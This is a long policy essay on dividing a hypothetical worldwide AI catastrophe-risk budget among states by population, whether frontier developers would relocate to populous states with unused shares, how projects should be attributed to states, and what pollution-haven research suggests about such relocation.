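# Relocating frontier AI development to populous states with unused risk shares

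## What a per-capita risk share is and who would have one to spare

A per-capita risk share is the part of a worldwide risk budget that one state would hold if governments divided the budget by population. The risk budget is an agreed limit on the yearly probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a global catastrophe, summed over all projects. It would apply to frontier development, which means training and improving the most capable AI models, including the research and experiments needed to do so. Running finished models for users would not count, so a bank in Mumbai that answers its customers with a chatbot would use none of India's share.

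No such budget exists, but the scheme is worth working through because it could add to the danger it is meant to cap. Dividing the budget by population would give large shares to India, Indonesia and Nigeria, which do little frontier development, and small ones to the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which host a good deal of AI computing or plan to. A developer without enough room in one country might then move to another with room to spare, as a factory might move to escape a pollution limit. The danger would grow if the new government watched the work less closely.

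### The formula

Write B for the risk budget, p for a state's population and P for the population of the world. The state's risk share is then

share = B × p / P

Suppose, for illustration, that governments settled on a risk budget of 0.1% a year, or one chance in a thousand. India, with 17.8% of the world's people, would hold 0.0178% a year, or about one chance in 5,600. The United States would hold about one in 24,000 and Singapore about one in 1.4 million. A state's unused share is its full share minus the yearly risk of the projects that count against it. A negative result means a shortfall.

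Adding up the risks of separate projects slightly overstates the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe, because the sum double-counts years in which two go wrong. For independent projects, the gap is tiny at this scale. Twenty projects at 0.005% each add up to 0.1%, while the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.09995%. The gap grows if a single flaw could bring down several projects together, but the sum still errs on the side of caution. A plain sum is also practical, because how much of the budget one project uses does not depend on what the others are doing.

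Equal shares per head are a familiar idea from climate policy, where some proposals give every person the same right to emit. In AI, the phrase "risk budget" has so far been used more narrowly. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) applies it to a single developer, which divides its total risk tolerance among different capabilities. A company willing to accept more risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks to improve its models' coding ability would allot more of its budget to cyber misuse. The framework measures risk in the same units as a per-capita share. In its invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a security level that has to keep the chance of a specified economic loss below 1% a year.

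*CENTRY* (2026) applies the idea to a single AI system. It sets a maximum risk for the system's datasets, another for its hardware and another for its models, then adds the three to get a total budget, B. The system counts as feasible only while its estimated risk, R, is no greater than B. The estimates update continually, so an operator can see how much of the budget each component is using. A world budget would need the same limits and continual estimates for states instead of components. Neither work divides anything among states.

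Even the single-developer version is some way from being put into practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety policies, and almost all scored below 10% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Meta did best, at 22%. xAI had put a figure on misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism) but had set no tolerance for loss of control, a large part of what a catastrophe budget would have to cover. No company expressed its tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. This is a serious gap for the scheme, because nobody can count a project against a state's share without first estimating the project's yearly probability of catastrophe.

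### Population and computing power

The population figures for the calculation are easy to find. Worldometer, a statistics website, publishes 2026 figures drawn from United Nations estimates. These are the newest of their kind, because the UN Population Division still lists *World Population Prospects 2024* as its main edition.

The risk side is harder, because nobody has estimated how much catastrophic risk each state hosts. The most convenient substitute is compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which AI models train and run. There is a reasonable case for using it, because a risk budget is about the most capable models, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute behind the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips have gone. Its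 *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

| State | Population in 2026 (millions) | Risk share (% of the budget) | AI compute since 2022 (% of the world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476.6 | 17.8 | within the other 18 |
| China | 1,412.9 | 17.0 | about 10 |
| United States | 349.0 | 4.2 | 72 |
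| Indonesia | 287.9 | 3.5 | within the other 18 |
| Nigeria | 242.4 | 2.9 | within the other 18 |
| United Arab Emirates | 11.6 | 0.14 | within the other 18 |
| Singapore | about 5.9 | 0.07 | within the other 18 |

"The other 18" covers every state except the United States and China, including those in Europe, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the Gulf.

Compute is a rough substitute for risk, partly because much of it has nothing to do with frontier development. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the top frontier laboratories were not using a large part of the world's AI compute, and the budget would also exempt the compute those laboratories use to serve customers. A country with many chips that only answer search queries would look dangerous on this measure, though it might be close to harmless.

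Capability also does not follow compute in a strict ratio. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection of its training data. Parameters are not compute, but the example shows how much skill can make up for size. Two equally capable models can also carry very different risks if one developer tests and secures its model and the other does not.

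A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a developer from a third. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count, but most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Chinese customers rent cloud compute outside China, which Epoch AI describes as generally legal under current US export controls. Smuggling makes compute even harder to attribute to a country. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

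None of this is likely to overturn the American figure, which is similar however it is measured. An older count of large chip clusters by Epoch AI gave the United States about three-quarters of world performance in May 2025. The American share of new compute is higher, at 78% for the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the October estimate. China's figure varies much more. It was 15% in the cluster count, and the news report puts it at 18% by number of chips but 10% by performance, because China relies more heavily on weaker chips.

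### Who is short and who has room

If today's projects exactly filled the budget and risk were proportional to compute, the United States would use 72% of the budget while holding a 4.2% share, a shortfall of about 68 percentage points. The Emirati and Singaporean shortfalls would be much smaller. All states other than the United States and China account for only about 18% of compute, so even if all of it were in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, their combined shortfall would be less than 18 points.

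The small states might still be worse placed relative to their size. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. Epoch AI's cluster data gives a very rough estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the finished site around 2030, while Stanford HAI puts the whole world's AI compute at 17.1 million. If the campus did only frontier development, the world would need about 14 billion H100-equivalents for the campus to fit within an Emirati share of 0.14%. That is an enormous problem for the UAE, but anyone setting a global budget would have to accommodate the American projects first.

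Unlike the United States, China would have an unused share, since it would hold 17% of the risk budget and use about 10%. This 7-point surplus is the least certain of the results. If China's use is 15%, as in the older cluster count, the surplus is 2 points, and by a count of chips alone there is none. The 7-point figure is probably closer to the truth because it is based on performance, which is a better guide to what a developer can train. Even so, a modest error in the estimate would be enough to eliminate the surplus.

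The relocation argument depends most on the populous states it names, but they have too little room for the whole American excess. India, Indonesia and Nigeria together hold 24.2% of the budget. If they used none of it themselves, they could take in a little over a third of the excess. China's spare 7 points would bring the total to 31%, though American developers are unlikely to go there. More than half of the world's spare room would be in other states, such as Pakistan, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, and the whole American excess would fill nearly all of the world's spare room.

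These results shift with the size of the budget. Let u stand for today's total risk as a fraction of B. American projects then draw 0.72u against a share of 0.042, and India, Indonesia and Nigeria can take the whole excess only if

0.72u − 0.042 ≤ 0.242

which requires u to be no more than about 0.39. In other words, governments would have to set the budget at least two and a half times as high as today's risk. Set it about seventeen times as high and the United States fits within its own share, with no reason for anyone to move. Set it below today's risk and no reshuffling of projects is enough, because some have to shrink or stop. Relocation to the three populous states could solve the American problem in full only in the band between about 2.5 and 17 times today's risk, and a government that regards today's risk as already too high would not choose a budget in that band.

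Which states have a surplus or a shortfall depends heavily on dividing the budget by population. If governments divided it by existing compute instead, the United States would hold 72% and have no shortfall.

### Projects that cannot be split

A frontier project's risk can't be moved between countries in arbitrary amounts, though the arithmetic so far has treated it as if it could. A state whose unused share covers only half of a project's risk can't host the project, unless states may pool their shares or lease them to one another.

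If a budget covers 20 equal projects, each needs 5% of it. India's 17.8% is enough for three, with 2.8% left over, and China's 17% is also enough for three. No other country can host even one, including the United States (4.2%), Indonesia and Nigeria, because none has 5% of the world's people. India and China can therefore host six of the 20 projects between them. The budget would cover the other fourteen, but the remaining 70% of it is split into pieces too small for a project.

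If 50 projects each need a 2% risk share, India and China can host eight each, the United States two, and Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh one each. Together, these countries can host 23 of the 50 projects.

| Equal projects in the budget | Each needs | India | China | United States | Indonesia | Nigeria | UAE | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
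| 50 | 2% | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 17 | 17 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A state can host its first project once the budget covers as many projects as the world's population divided by the state's own, rounded up. That number is 24 for the United States, 29 for Indonesia and 35 for Nigeria. Worldometer's *United Arab Emirates Population (LIVE)* gives the UAE 11.57 million people in mid-2026, which makes its number about 717. Singapore's is about 1,400. The number of developers working at the frontier today is far closer to 20 than to 700.

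Indivisibility therefore narrows the list of destinations. If American developers ran 14 of the 20 projects, in line with their country's share of compute, all 14 would need a new host. India could take three, but Indonesia and Nigeria could take none, despite their combined 530 million people. With 50 projects, American developers would run 36. Two could stay at home and ten could go to India, Indonesia and Nigeria, but none of the four states could host the other 24. Real projects also differ in size, and the largest are the most likely to carry the most risk. Any project that needed more than 17.8% of the budget could not run in any country, even India.

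### What the relocation argument assumes

Unused shares on their own do not move anyone. To get from the table above to frontier laboratories in Gujarat or Lagos, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The shares bind. Governments enforce the budget, they set it low enough that some developers run out of room, and a state that overdraws its share faces a cost it cares about.
2. A project draws on the share of its host state, the state on whose territory the development takes place. The agreement could instead charge the home state, where the developer has its headquarters, and the two often come apart: Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to only one.
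3. Developers respond to a limit of this kind by moving, rather than by making their projects safer, buying room from someone else, lobbying for a larger budget or scaling back.
4. A spare share outweighs the other reasons for putting a project in one place rather than another, among them electricity, chips, staff and the wishes of the developer's own government.
5. The populous states are able to host frontier development and willing to do so. A state might prefer to leave its share unused, or to keep it for developers of its own.

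If all five hold, frontier development moves. For the move to make the world less safe, a sixth premise has to hold as well:

6. Oversight in the new host state is weaker, and the real risk of a project rises as a result. Oversight here covers the legal duties, testing, inspection, security and power to stop a project that a state applies to developers. The oversight factor expresses the change as a number: the real risk of a project in the host state divided by the real risk of the same project in its home state. At a factor of 1 the move changes nothing, and at a factor of 2 a project that takes up 5% of the budget on paper takes up 10% in fact.

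## Which state's share a project uses up

Nothing in the idea of a risk budget settles which state's share a project uses up. Governments would need an attribution rule, and the prediction that developers will move to India, Indonesia or Nigeria assumes one rule in particular. There are three obvious candidates:

- Under a territory rule, a project draws on the share of the state where the training runs, which is where the chips are.
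- Under an ownership rule, it draws on the share of the state where the developer, or the parent company that controls it, has its headquarters.
- Under a use rule, it draws on the shares of the states where the model's customers are, in proportion to how much they use it.

If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it mainly in Europe, the project uses up the UAE's share under a territory rule, the United States' share under an ownership rule, and mainly the shares of European states under a use rule.

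### The parallel in carbon accounting

Climate policy has the same problem. Under the UN's climate convention, each country submits an inventory of the greenhouse gases emitted on its own territory. Peters (2008), in *From production-based to consumption-based national emission inventories*, discusses two criticisms of this boundary. It leaves out international transport, and it may cause carbon leakage, in which an increase elsewhere undoes part of one country's cut. A country that closes its steelworks and imports the steel reports lower emissions, though the atmosphere may be no better off. The alternative is to charge emissions to the country that consumes the goods:

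consumption-based emissions = production-based emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

Counting emissions by consumption instead of production makes a big difference to some countries. Davis and Caldeira (2010), in *Consumption-Based Accounting of CO2 Emissions*, found that 23% of the world's CO2 emissions in 2004, or 6.2 billion tonnes, came from producing goods and services that were traded internationally. On net, China exported 22.5% of the emissions it produced, so for every 100 tonnes it produced, its consumption account showed 77.5. The United States was a net importer, and its net imports made up 10.8% of its consumption-based total.

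The two accounts can move in opposite directions. *Global methane footprints growth and drivers 1990-2023* reports that New Zealand's production-based methane emissions fell by 2.8% between 2013 and 2023, while its consumption-based emissions rose by 49.3%. According to the same study, outsourcing to regions with less efficient technology could also raise global emissions. This possible increase is the closest parallel to an oversight factor above 1.

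A territory rule for AI corresponds to the UN's emissions inventories, and a use rule to consumption-based ones. The ownership rule resembles the way some accounts treat ships and aircraft. *City-level climate change mitigation in China* distinguishes territorial accounts from strictly production-based ones, which typically assign international shipping and aviation to the operator's country. A training run is a bit like a ship, since its operator can move it to any place with enough chips.

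### What each rule rewards

A territory rule rewards moving data centres. A developer whose home state has used up its share can lease chips in India, and none of the project will then count against the home state, even if the developer keeps its headquarters and customers where they are. Negotiators might choose this rule anyway because it is the easiest to enforce. Chips are kept in buildings that use a lot of electricity, and the host government can send inspectors. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" in a post (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

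Under an ownership rule, the lease in India doesn't help, because the project still uses up the American share. The developer would have to move its headquarters instead. The rule also removes most of the UAE's problem if the tenants of its planned campus are American companies. Their projects would count against the American share, and only projects by the UAE's own developers would count against the UAE's. The American shortfall doesn't shrink, and may grow, because training that American companies do abroad would also count.

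A use rule removes most of the reason to move either. Let c be the fraction of the world's AI use that comes from one state's customers, and let R be the combined yearly risk of all projects. The state's charge is then R × c, while its risk share is still B × p / P. It runs short only if

c / (p / P) > B / R

When projects exactly fill the budget, the right-hand side is 1, so a state is short only if its people use more AI per head than the world average. If Americans accounted for 20% of use (an invented figure), the United States would be about 16 percentage points short, compared with 68 under the territory rule, and no developer could reduce that shortfall by moving its servers.

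Developers might also refuse customers in states that had used up their shares, or sell through resellers who hide where the customers are. Ordinary supply chains cause difficulties too. If an Indian software company builds an American model into a product for German hospitals, the agreement has to specify whether India or Germany is the user. *Towards a unified carbon accounting landscape* describes consumption-based accounts as assigning the burden to the end user, and notes that consumers can then help suppliers improve or switch to products with a lower impact. An attractive feature of the rule is that a state would have a similar reason to prefer safer developers if its citizens' use of AI counted against its share.

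The serious weakness of a use rule is that a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on three models the company had not released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, the newest scored 186.3 on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The best Claude model on sale scored 179.4. A use rule would count the company's most capable model against no state's share unless Anthropic counted as the customer, in which case the rule would work like an ownership rule.

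Governments could also combine rules, for example by assigning half of an AI project's risk to the host state and half to its customers' states. Davis and Caldeira suggest that sharing responsibility between producers and consumers might make a climate agreement easier to reach. Under an even split, moving a project that needs 5% of the budget would free 2.5 points of the old host's share instead of 5, so developers would gain less by moving. But they would have more places to go, because the new host would need only 2.5 points for its half. Indonesia and Nigeria might now qualify, if their own citizens' use of AI left them enough room.

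### Buying a share instead of moving

Even under a territory rule, a developer has no need to move if it can buy an unused share and apply it at home. Suppose that states may sell their shares at a price of q per percentage point, and that a project needs r points. Let H be the cost of running the project at home and A the cost of running it abroad, both before paying for any share. If the foreign host charges a fee f for the use of its share, the developer compares

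H + qr (stay and buy) with A + f (move)

The host could sell the same r points on the market for qr, so it loses money if it accepts less. If it charges the market price (f = qr), moving is worthwhile only if A is below H, which means the foreign site would be cheaper even without a risk budget. The share itself gives the developer a reason to move only if the host offers it below the market price.

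For example, suppose a point costs $1 billion, the project needs five, and building in India costs $2 billion more than building at home. To attract the project, India would have to let the developer use five points of its share for less than $3 billion, when it could sell them for $5 billion. A government that badly wanted the industry might do this, but it would be subsidising a data centre, which it could do without a risk budget.

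If nobody may buy shares, a developer without room at home must either move or give up the project, so it will move whenever the project is worth more than A + f. It could still accept a remote site with expensive electricity.

Trade also helps with projects that are too big for most states. If each project needs 5% of the budget, the United States, India, Indonesia and Nigeria have room for only three between them, all in India. If the United States could buy the other three states' entire shares, it would hold 28.4% and could run five projects at home. Buying shares would therefore keep more frontier development going than moving projects would, and all five projects would remain under American oversight.

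A spare share therefore leads to relocation only if the share must be used in its holder's territory or governments restrict trade in some other way. Governments might have reasons to impose such restrictions. India could prefer data centres and jobs to money from selling its share, and many governments would dislike a market in which rich countries buy permission to endanger everyone.

The states would also disagree about who should collect the money. *The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions* (Davis, Peters and Caldeira, 2011) argues that if a carbon price were unavoidable at some point along the supply chain, every party along the chain would try to impose it and collect the revenue. In AI, the host state, the home state and the customers' states would each have reason to favour the attribution rule that gives it the payment. I expect a populous state with few developers and few paying customers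 to argue for attribution by territory.

### Four hard cases

The rules are simple when a company trains and sells a model in its home state, but their results are less obvious in the cases below.

| Case | Territory | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US firm trains in a leased Indian data centre | India | United States | Customers' states |
| One training run is split across three countries | All three, by a formula still to be agreed | Developer's home state | Customers' states |
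| Researchers in San Francisco use chips in Nigeria | Nigeria, if only chips count | United States | Customers' states |
| A model trained in India has its weights copied to the US | India for the training, the US for later improvements | Home state of whoever is developing it | Customers' states |

The easiest case is an American firm that leases a data centre in India. Under a territory rule, the project uses up India's share, whoever owns the building. An ownership rule has to go by the developer's nationality rather than the chip owner's, because most frontier developers rent their chips. Otherwise a French company training on Microsoft's chips would use up the American share. The rule also has to count the developer's parent company, or the American firm could set up an Indian subsidiary and call the project Indian.

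A territory rule is harder to apply to a training run split across three countries. The natural formula divides the project's risk among the hosts in proportion to the computing done in each. If a project with a 5% risk were split equally, each host would need an unused share of only about 1.7%, which even the United States, Indonesia and Nigeria have. Splitting the run would get around a ban on pooling shares.

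The danger doesn't divide neatly among the sites. In the simplest method of splitting a run, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their results. A thief who breaks into any one of them gets the whole model. Governments could count the full 5% against each host, but a single project would then use up 15% of the budget, and none of these three states could take part. A third option is to count everything against the state where the run is coordinated, which would encourage developers to put the coordinating site in whichever state has the largest unused share.

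Splitting a project among three states also causes problems if projects count only above some amount of training compute, since each third might fall below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the cumulative computation used to train a model. A global agreement would need to do the same across borders, and the three hosts would have to compare their records.

The territory rule handles research poorly when a frontier project's chips are in Nigeria but the people who decide what to try next are in San Francisco. Counting only the chips is simple and can be checked, but it uses up Nigeria's share on a project whose staff, management and most valuable ideas are all under American jurisdiction.

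The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit on ordinary storage devices. If the developer copies them to the United States and only runs the model for customers there, no frontier development takes place in the country, and the project uses none of the American share. If American staff improve the model further, some of the risk should count against the American share, but it is difficult to say how much.

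*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) studies a similar problem within single jurisdictions. It recommends counting fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. It also estimates that reusing a model, for instance by training a new one on its outputs, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A developer could therefore train a large model in India and use it to produce a strong successor at home with a fraction of the compute.

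Compute is an especially poor guide to the split because later training can add so much capability. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. 机器之心 reports that three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but capability scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. If a developer did the first stage in India and the second in California, India might be using up its share on the less important part.

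### Moving servers and moving development

If a territory rule counts only chips, a developer can satisfy it by moving servers while leaving frontier development largely where it was. How much of that development can stay depends on how much AI progress comes from better methods rather than large training runs.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, which is strong evidence for the importance of methods. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's co-founders, added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The main Californian and New York laws on frontier AI begin to apply at that threshold, so a territory rule that used it would not have counted most of those models against any state's share. Kaplan thinks a developer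 might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single training run.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. Companies can move these improvements between countries as code and as staff knowledge. A company can train in Lagos with methods its staff developed in San Francisco, then bring the results back.

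Kaplan also says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year, though Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that work at any scale from those that help only with large amounts of compute, and finds that the latter often bring the largest gains. A developer that moved only its final training run would still need many chips for research, and a territory rule would have to count those too.

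The distinction may also be fading as AI takes over research. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is about right, AI running on chips is doing a growing share of the research. Moving the chips to Nigeria would then move a good part of the development too, even if every human researcher stayed in San Francisco.

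### Charging the developer

Attaching the obligation to the company would avoid the need to trace each run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for doing this in national law. In its example, the rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever the size of its individual models.

They argue, in part, that training compute is hard to define. It is unclear whether to include the computing that generates synthetic data, failed runs, or the work of an older model that discovered the new model's design. A world risk budget would also have to account for where each of these took place. The synthetic data might come from Singapore, the failed run from Texas and the final run from India.

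They also point to dangers that have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a poorly guarded algorithmic secret, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. If the secret is in San Francisco, counting the project against Nigeria's share because the chips are there does nothing to prevent the theft. A rule that covers the whole company puts the duty on the people who can prevent it.

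One objection is that companies will split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already deal with this, for example with the tests banking regulators use to decide whether several firms are under common control. They expect evasion to be easy to spot because only a few companies are involved, perhaps five to ten in the United States. I find this convincing for one country's law. But a common-control test only identifies which companies form a group, and an ownership rule also has to assign that group to a country.

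If legal registration decides which state's share a project uses up, a developer could change its home state with little more than paperwork. The agreement could instead base this on where senior managers and most researchers work. There is some precedent in the US chip rule of November 2026, which already uses the location of a customer's headquarters. A developer that wanted to use India's share would then have to persuade its leadership and much of its research staff to live there, which is much harder than leasing a data centre.

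## What research on pollution havens found

Economists have studied for decades whether factories leave countries that make pollution expensive. Their work is directly relevant to the assumption that a developer without room in its home state's risk share would move. Stricter rules push some production abroad, but usually only a little, and mostly in industries that move easily.

### The effect and the hypothesis

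A pollution haven effect occurs when stricter environmental rules in one place shift some polluting production or trade elsewhere, other things equal. The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with weak rules because their rules are weak. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, points out that a strong effect is necessary for the hypothesis to be true but doesn't prove it. Rules may influence where a factory goes and still matter less than wages, ore deposits or the distance to customers.

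Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, compared the 20 US manufacturing sectors that spent most on pollution control with the 20 that spent least. US net imports from Canada, a rich country with presumably strict rules, were higher in the dirty sectors, while net imports from Mexico were, if anything, higher in the clean ones. This is the reverse of what the pollution haven hypothesis predicts, and the likely reasons are Canada's natural resources and Mexico's advantage in labour-intensive work. But the study did find a pollution haven effect, because net imports from both countries grew most in the sectors where US pollution control costs rose most. For Mexico, this pattern was not statistically significant in the simple comparison, but it held up in the fuller analysis.

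Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2013) explain in *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness* that testing the two ideas takes different evidence. To measure the effect, researchers need rules that tighten for some plants and not for others, which can happen inside one country. To test the hypothesis, they need a fall in trade barriers between countries with different rules, such as the one under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Cherniwchan found that US tariff cuts under NAFTA led American plants to emit less dust, lead and toxic chemicals, and he found no sign that the plants had sent their dirty production abroad.

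A binding risk share would tighten the limit at home without changing trade barriers, so the evidence on the pollution haven effect is the more relevant of the two. The developers in the relocation argument would also move to India for its unused risk share, regardless of how strict its regulators are. Evidence that industries rarely seek out weak rules is therefore only partly reassuring, because a developer could end up under weak oversight without seeking it.

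### From national income to trade

The hypothesis took its modern form in a 1994 paper by Brian Copeland and M. Scott Taylor. Taylor later laid out its reasoning as a chain of causes:

1. A country's workers, capital and technology, together with world prices, determine its income.
2. People with higher incomes want a cleaner environment, so their government sets stricter rules.
3. Stricter rules raise production costs, most of all in the industries that pollute most.
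4. Differences in cost determine what each country exports, and dirty production shifts to the country with weaker rules.
5. The shift changes pollution, prices and incomes in both countries, and these changes feed back into the rules.

In the 1994 model, a rich North and a poor South differ only in their human capital, roughly the skills of their workers. Each government weighs the income from dirty industry against the harm to its own people. Once the two countries trade freely, dirty production moves South. Pollution falls in the North but rises in the South and in the world as a whole, because the dirtiest industries now operate under the South's lower standards. The relocation argument implies the same result for AI if the oversight factor is above 1.

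Trade still improves welfare in this model because pollution stays in the country that produces it and each government has already counted the harm. An AI catastrophe would also harm people outside the host state. If India's government considered only its own citizens, it would count less than a fifth of the people at risk, and Nigeria's would count about 3%. Copeland and Taylor later extended the model to pollution that crosses borders and found that the predicted pattern of trade stayed the same.

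The link between income and strict environmental rules is less direct than the model suggests. Taylor describes a study of 118 countries by Fredriksson and Mani, who found that income per head had no direct influence on environmental strictness once they accounted for political stability and honest government. Income did predict stability and honesty, so it may affect strictness through them.

The risk-share scheme allots shares by population, regardless of poverty, so a populous state could have both a large unused share and strict oversight. The danger is in populous states with weak oversight. Fredriksson and Mani's result is a reason to examine each government's institutions instead of inferring weak oversight from low income.

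In another model Taylor reviews, by Elbers and Withagen, skilled workers leave places that weak rules have made dirty, which gives governments a reason not to weaken their rules too far. This seems unlikely to work for catastrophic risk, because a researcher who leaves Lagos for London doesn't escape it.

### Why early studies found so little

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) starts from the puzzling conclusion of a 1995 survey by Jaffe and colleagues that environmental rules cost polluting industries a good deal but had not appreciably changed patterns of trade. The usual explanation was that the costs were too small to matter, averaging about 1% of what American manufacturers spent on materials.

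Levinson and Taylor blamed the early results on the studies' methods. Most of the studies compared different industries at a single time, so they couldn't separate the effect of rules from other differences between, say, pulp mills and toy makers. Researchers also couldn't observe how strict foreign rules were.

Another problem is that regulation and industry influence each other. Suppose a sector has two equally large industries, which spend 2% and 10% of their value added on pollution control, an average of 6%. The government then tightens its rules, the figures rise to 3% and 15%, and the dirtier industry moves abroad. The sector's average spending falls to 3%, and its imports rise. A researcher who used spending to measure strictness would conclude that imports rose as rules became laxer, when the rules had become stricter.

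Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Manufacturing shifted towards cleaner sectors after 1974, and Levinson and Taylor found that pollution control costs would have risen more steeply than the official totals did if the mix of industries had stayed the same.

Their remedy was to follow 132 sectors from 1977 to 1986 and look at changes within each one. In simplified form, they estimated

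N = aθ + bT + sector effect + year effect + error

where N is a sector's net imports as a fraction of the value of US shipments, θ is pollution control costs as a fraction of value added, and T is the tariff. The sector effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about an industry, and the year effect absorbs whatever happens to all of them at once. The number of interest is a, the response of net imports to control costs.

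This still leaves the problem that imports and measured costs influence each other. Levinson and Taylor addressed it by predicting each sector's costs from local incomes and other sectors' pollution in the states where the sector had been concentrated in 1977. A furniture maker surrounded by steel mills may face different rules from one surrounded by farms, for reasons unrelated to furniture imports.

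| Levinson and Taylor's estimates | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Response a, using actual control costs | 0.064 | 0.529 |
| Response a, using predicted control costs | 0.144 | 0.792 |
| Extra net imports in the average sector, using predicted costs | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in two-way trade in the average sector | $154 million | $601 million |

With the predicted costs, a 1% rise in a sector's control costs increased net imports from Mexico by about 0.4% and from Canada by about 0.6%. For the average sector, higher control costs explain about a tenth of the growth in trade. The effect was probably larger in the sectors whose costs rose much more.

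The exact size is uncertain because the predictors fail a standard statistical check (the Sargan test) of whether they affect trade only through control costs. But the estimates stayed positive in all eight versions that Levinson and Taylor tried, ranging from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada. *Pollution Havens* (2022) also notes that studies of American net imports don't show how or where production and pollution changed abroad.

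### Which industries move

An average over all industries can hide a strong response in a few of them. Ederington and colleagues looked for such differences among 382 American industries between 1978 and 1992. Across all the industries, they estimated that a 20% rise in an industry's pollution control costs relative to others raised its net imports by less than 1%. They then tested three explanations for this small effect.

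One explanation was that most trade takes place between rich countries with similar rules, and the evidence supported it. The response was about five times as large for trade with countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states.

Another was that some industries can't easily move. Ederington and colleagues measured this by the cost of transporting the product, the value of an industry's buildings and structures, and how tightly its firms cluster together. A 1% rise in control costs increased net imports by about 0.32% in industries that were mobile on all three measures and by 0.04% in industries that were immobile on all three. Most of the difference came from buildings and structures. In the version of the analysis that uses this measure alone, the response to control costs is

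response = 2.12 − 5.47 × F

where F is the value of an industry's structures divided by its yearly shipments. At the average F of 0.237, the response is 0.82. It falls to zero when structures are worth about 39% of a year's shipments. Cement works and pulp mills rank among the industries with the highest F, and publishers are among those with the lowest. The dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move, which helps explain why early studies found so little.

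Ederington and colleagues found no support for the remaining, traditional explanation that only industries with high pollution control costs would respond. If anything, industries that spent more on pollution control responded less, and this difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for mobility.

The OECD's *Global value chains, environmental policies, and the Pollution Haven hypothesis* summarises later, broader work by Koźluk and Timiliotis on 29 countries between 1990 and 2009. They found no effect of environmental rules on total trade, but exports from dirty industries were about 4% lower when the exporting country's rules were moderately stricter than the importing country's.

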